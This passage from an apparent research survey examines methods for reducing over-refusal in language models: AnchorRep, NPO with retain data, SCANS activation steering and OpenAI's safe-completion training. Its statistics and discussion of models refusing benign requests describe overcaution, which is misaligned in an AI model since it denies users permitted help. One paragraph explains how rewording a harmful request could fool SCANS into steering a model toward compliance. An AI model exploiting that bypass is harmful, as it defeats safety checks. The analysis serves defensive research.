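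However, movement in hidden states does not fully explain the refusals of benign requests. A version without repulsion kept the borderline prompts closest to the anchor's arrangement, yet refused many more benign requests than the final version. Its loss still pulled harmful prompts towards refusal, and apparently pulled some benign ones too.

### Retain data and borderline examples

To preserve normal answers to benign requests, AnchorRep trains on 200 borderline questions from XSTest alongside ordinary text. Two loss terms keep the model's hidden states and output probabilities on these questions close to their original values. The hidden-state term gives benign and borderline prompts five times the weight of harmful ones. None of the five models tested gave garbled answers to benign requests, and their refusal rates on OR-Bench changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 percentage points.

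Results on a separate benchmark, FalseReject, were less consistent. Refusals of benign requests fell by 8 points on Mistral but rose by 12.8 on Vicuna. Borderline examples from one source evidently don't cover every kind of borderline request. X-Boundary's separation term, which also relies on borderline questions, reduced refusals of benign requests too.

Retain data can also fail to reduce refusals of benign requests. Yousefpour and colleagues trained NPO with and without retain data, in this case a set of safe text. On Mistral, adding it raised the share of benign WildJailbreak prompts answered from 50 to 70 percent. On Llama-3, it lowered the share from 76 to 43.2 percent, while also making the model safer. They don't explain the difference, but one possibility is that the safe text included refusals of harmful requests, so the term meant to preserve helpfulness also taught the model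 to refuse.

### Correcting refusals while the model runs

Cao and colleagues' method, SCANS, leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden states during use. They first compute a refusal vector v as a difference of means over 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. For each new request, SCANS then decides whether to push the model towards refusal or away from it:

$$h' = h + \sigma\,\alpha\,v$$

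Here α sets the strength, and σ is 1 for a request that looks harmful and −1 for one that looks benign. To choose σ, SCANS adds an agreeable opening such as "Sure" after the request and measures how the hidden state changes. If the change resembles the average change for harmful requests, σ is 1. SCANS applies the correction only to the middle layers, where the refusal vector makes words such as "cannot" and "reject" more probable.

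| Refused, before → after (%) | XSTest, safe | XSTest, unsafe | OKTest (300 safe questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0 → 9.2 | 100.0 → 93.5 | 53.7 → 0.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 34.4 → 7.2 | 99.5 → 97.5 | 20.3 → 0.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 20.8 → 5.6 | 88.0 → 87.0 | 19.0 → 3.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.8 → 9.2 | 98.0 → 93.5 | 19.3 → 3.3 |

On average, SCANS cut refusals of safe XSTest questions by 24.7 points and refusals of unsafe ones by 3.5. These models are old, but the result is informative about text training. Even when Llama-2 refused a harmless question, its hidden states contained enough information to distinguish the question from a harmful one, so the fault lay in how the model used that information.

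If SCANS misclassifies a harmful request as benign, it can make the model comply with a request it would otherwise have refused. Suppose a model refuses when its hidden state has a component above 2 along the refusal vector, and a harmful request produces a component of 3. If SCANS subtracts 2, the component falls to 1 and the model complies. Persuasive rewording can make a harmful request look benign in hidden-state space, so this could well happen. Cao and colleagues' main safety tests use plain harmful requests, which are easier to classify correctly.

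### Safe-completion training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how OpenAI addressed over-refusal when training GPT-5, by judging the model's answers instead of the intention behind each request. The motivating example is a technical question about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered it in full but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. When refusal depends on how a request sounds, a model can give a harmful answer to one wording of a question and needlessly refuse another.

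The new training first teaches the model three kinds of response, which are a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a user asks how lottery scams persuade people. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A scam email might score 0 for safety, so its reward would be 0 however helpful it is. A general explanation of the usual tricks might score 1 for safety and 0.8 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.8. Needless refusal therefore lowers the reward, which would not happen with a loss that only rewards refusal.

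OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in a controlled experiment on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its failures were less severe.

The helpfulness result needs some caution because OpenAI averaged it only over answers judged safe. The average includes curt refusals but excludes detailed answers judged unsafe, so a model that gives more of those detailed answers can look less helpful than it is. The evaluation is also OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't inspect its prompts.

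No one has compared safe-completion training with RR or RepBend on the same model, so it is unknown how well it would work under prefilling or in an unfamiliar language. But it can reduce over-refusal by supervising only the output. It also complicates measurement because a good safe completion may open with an apology and then give useful general help. A search for refusal phrases would count that response as a refusal, and a judge that scores only compliance would need a threshold for how much help is enough.
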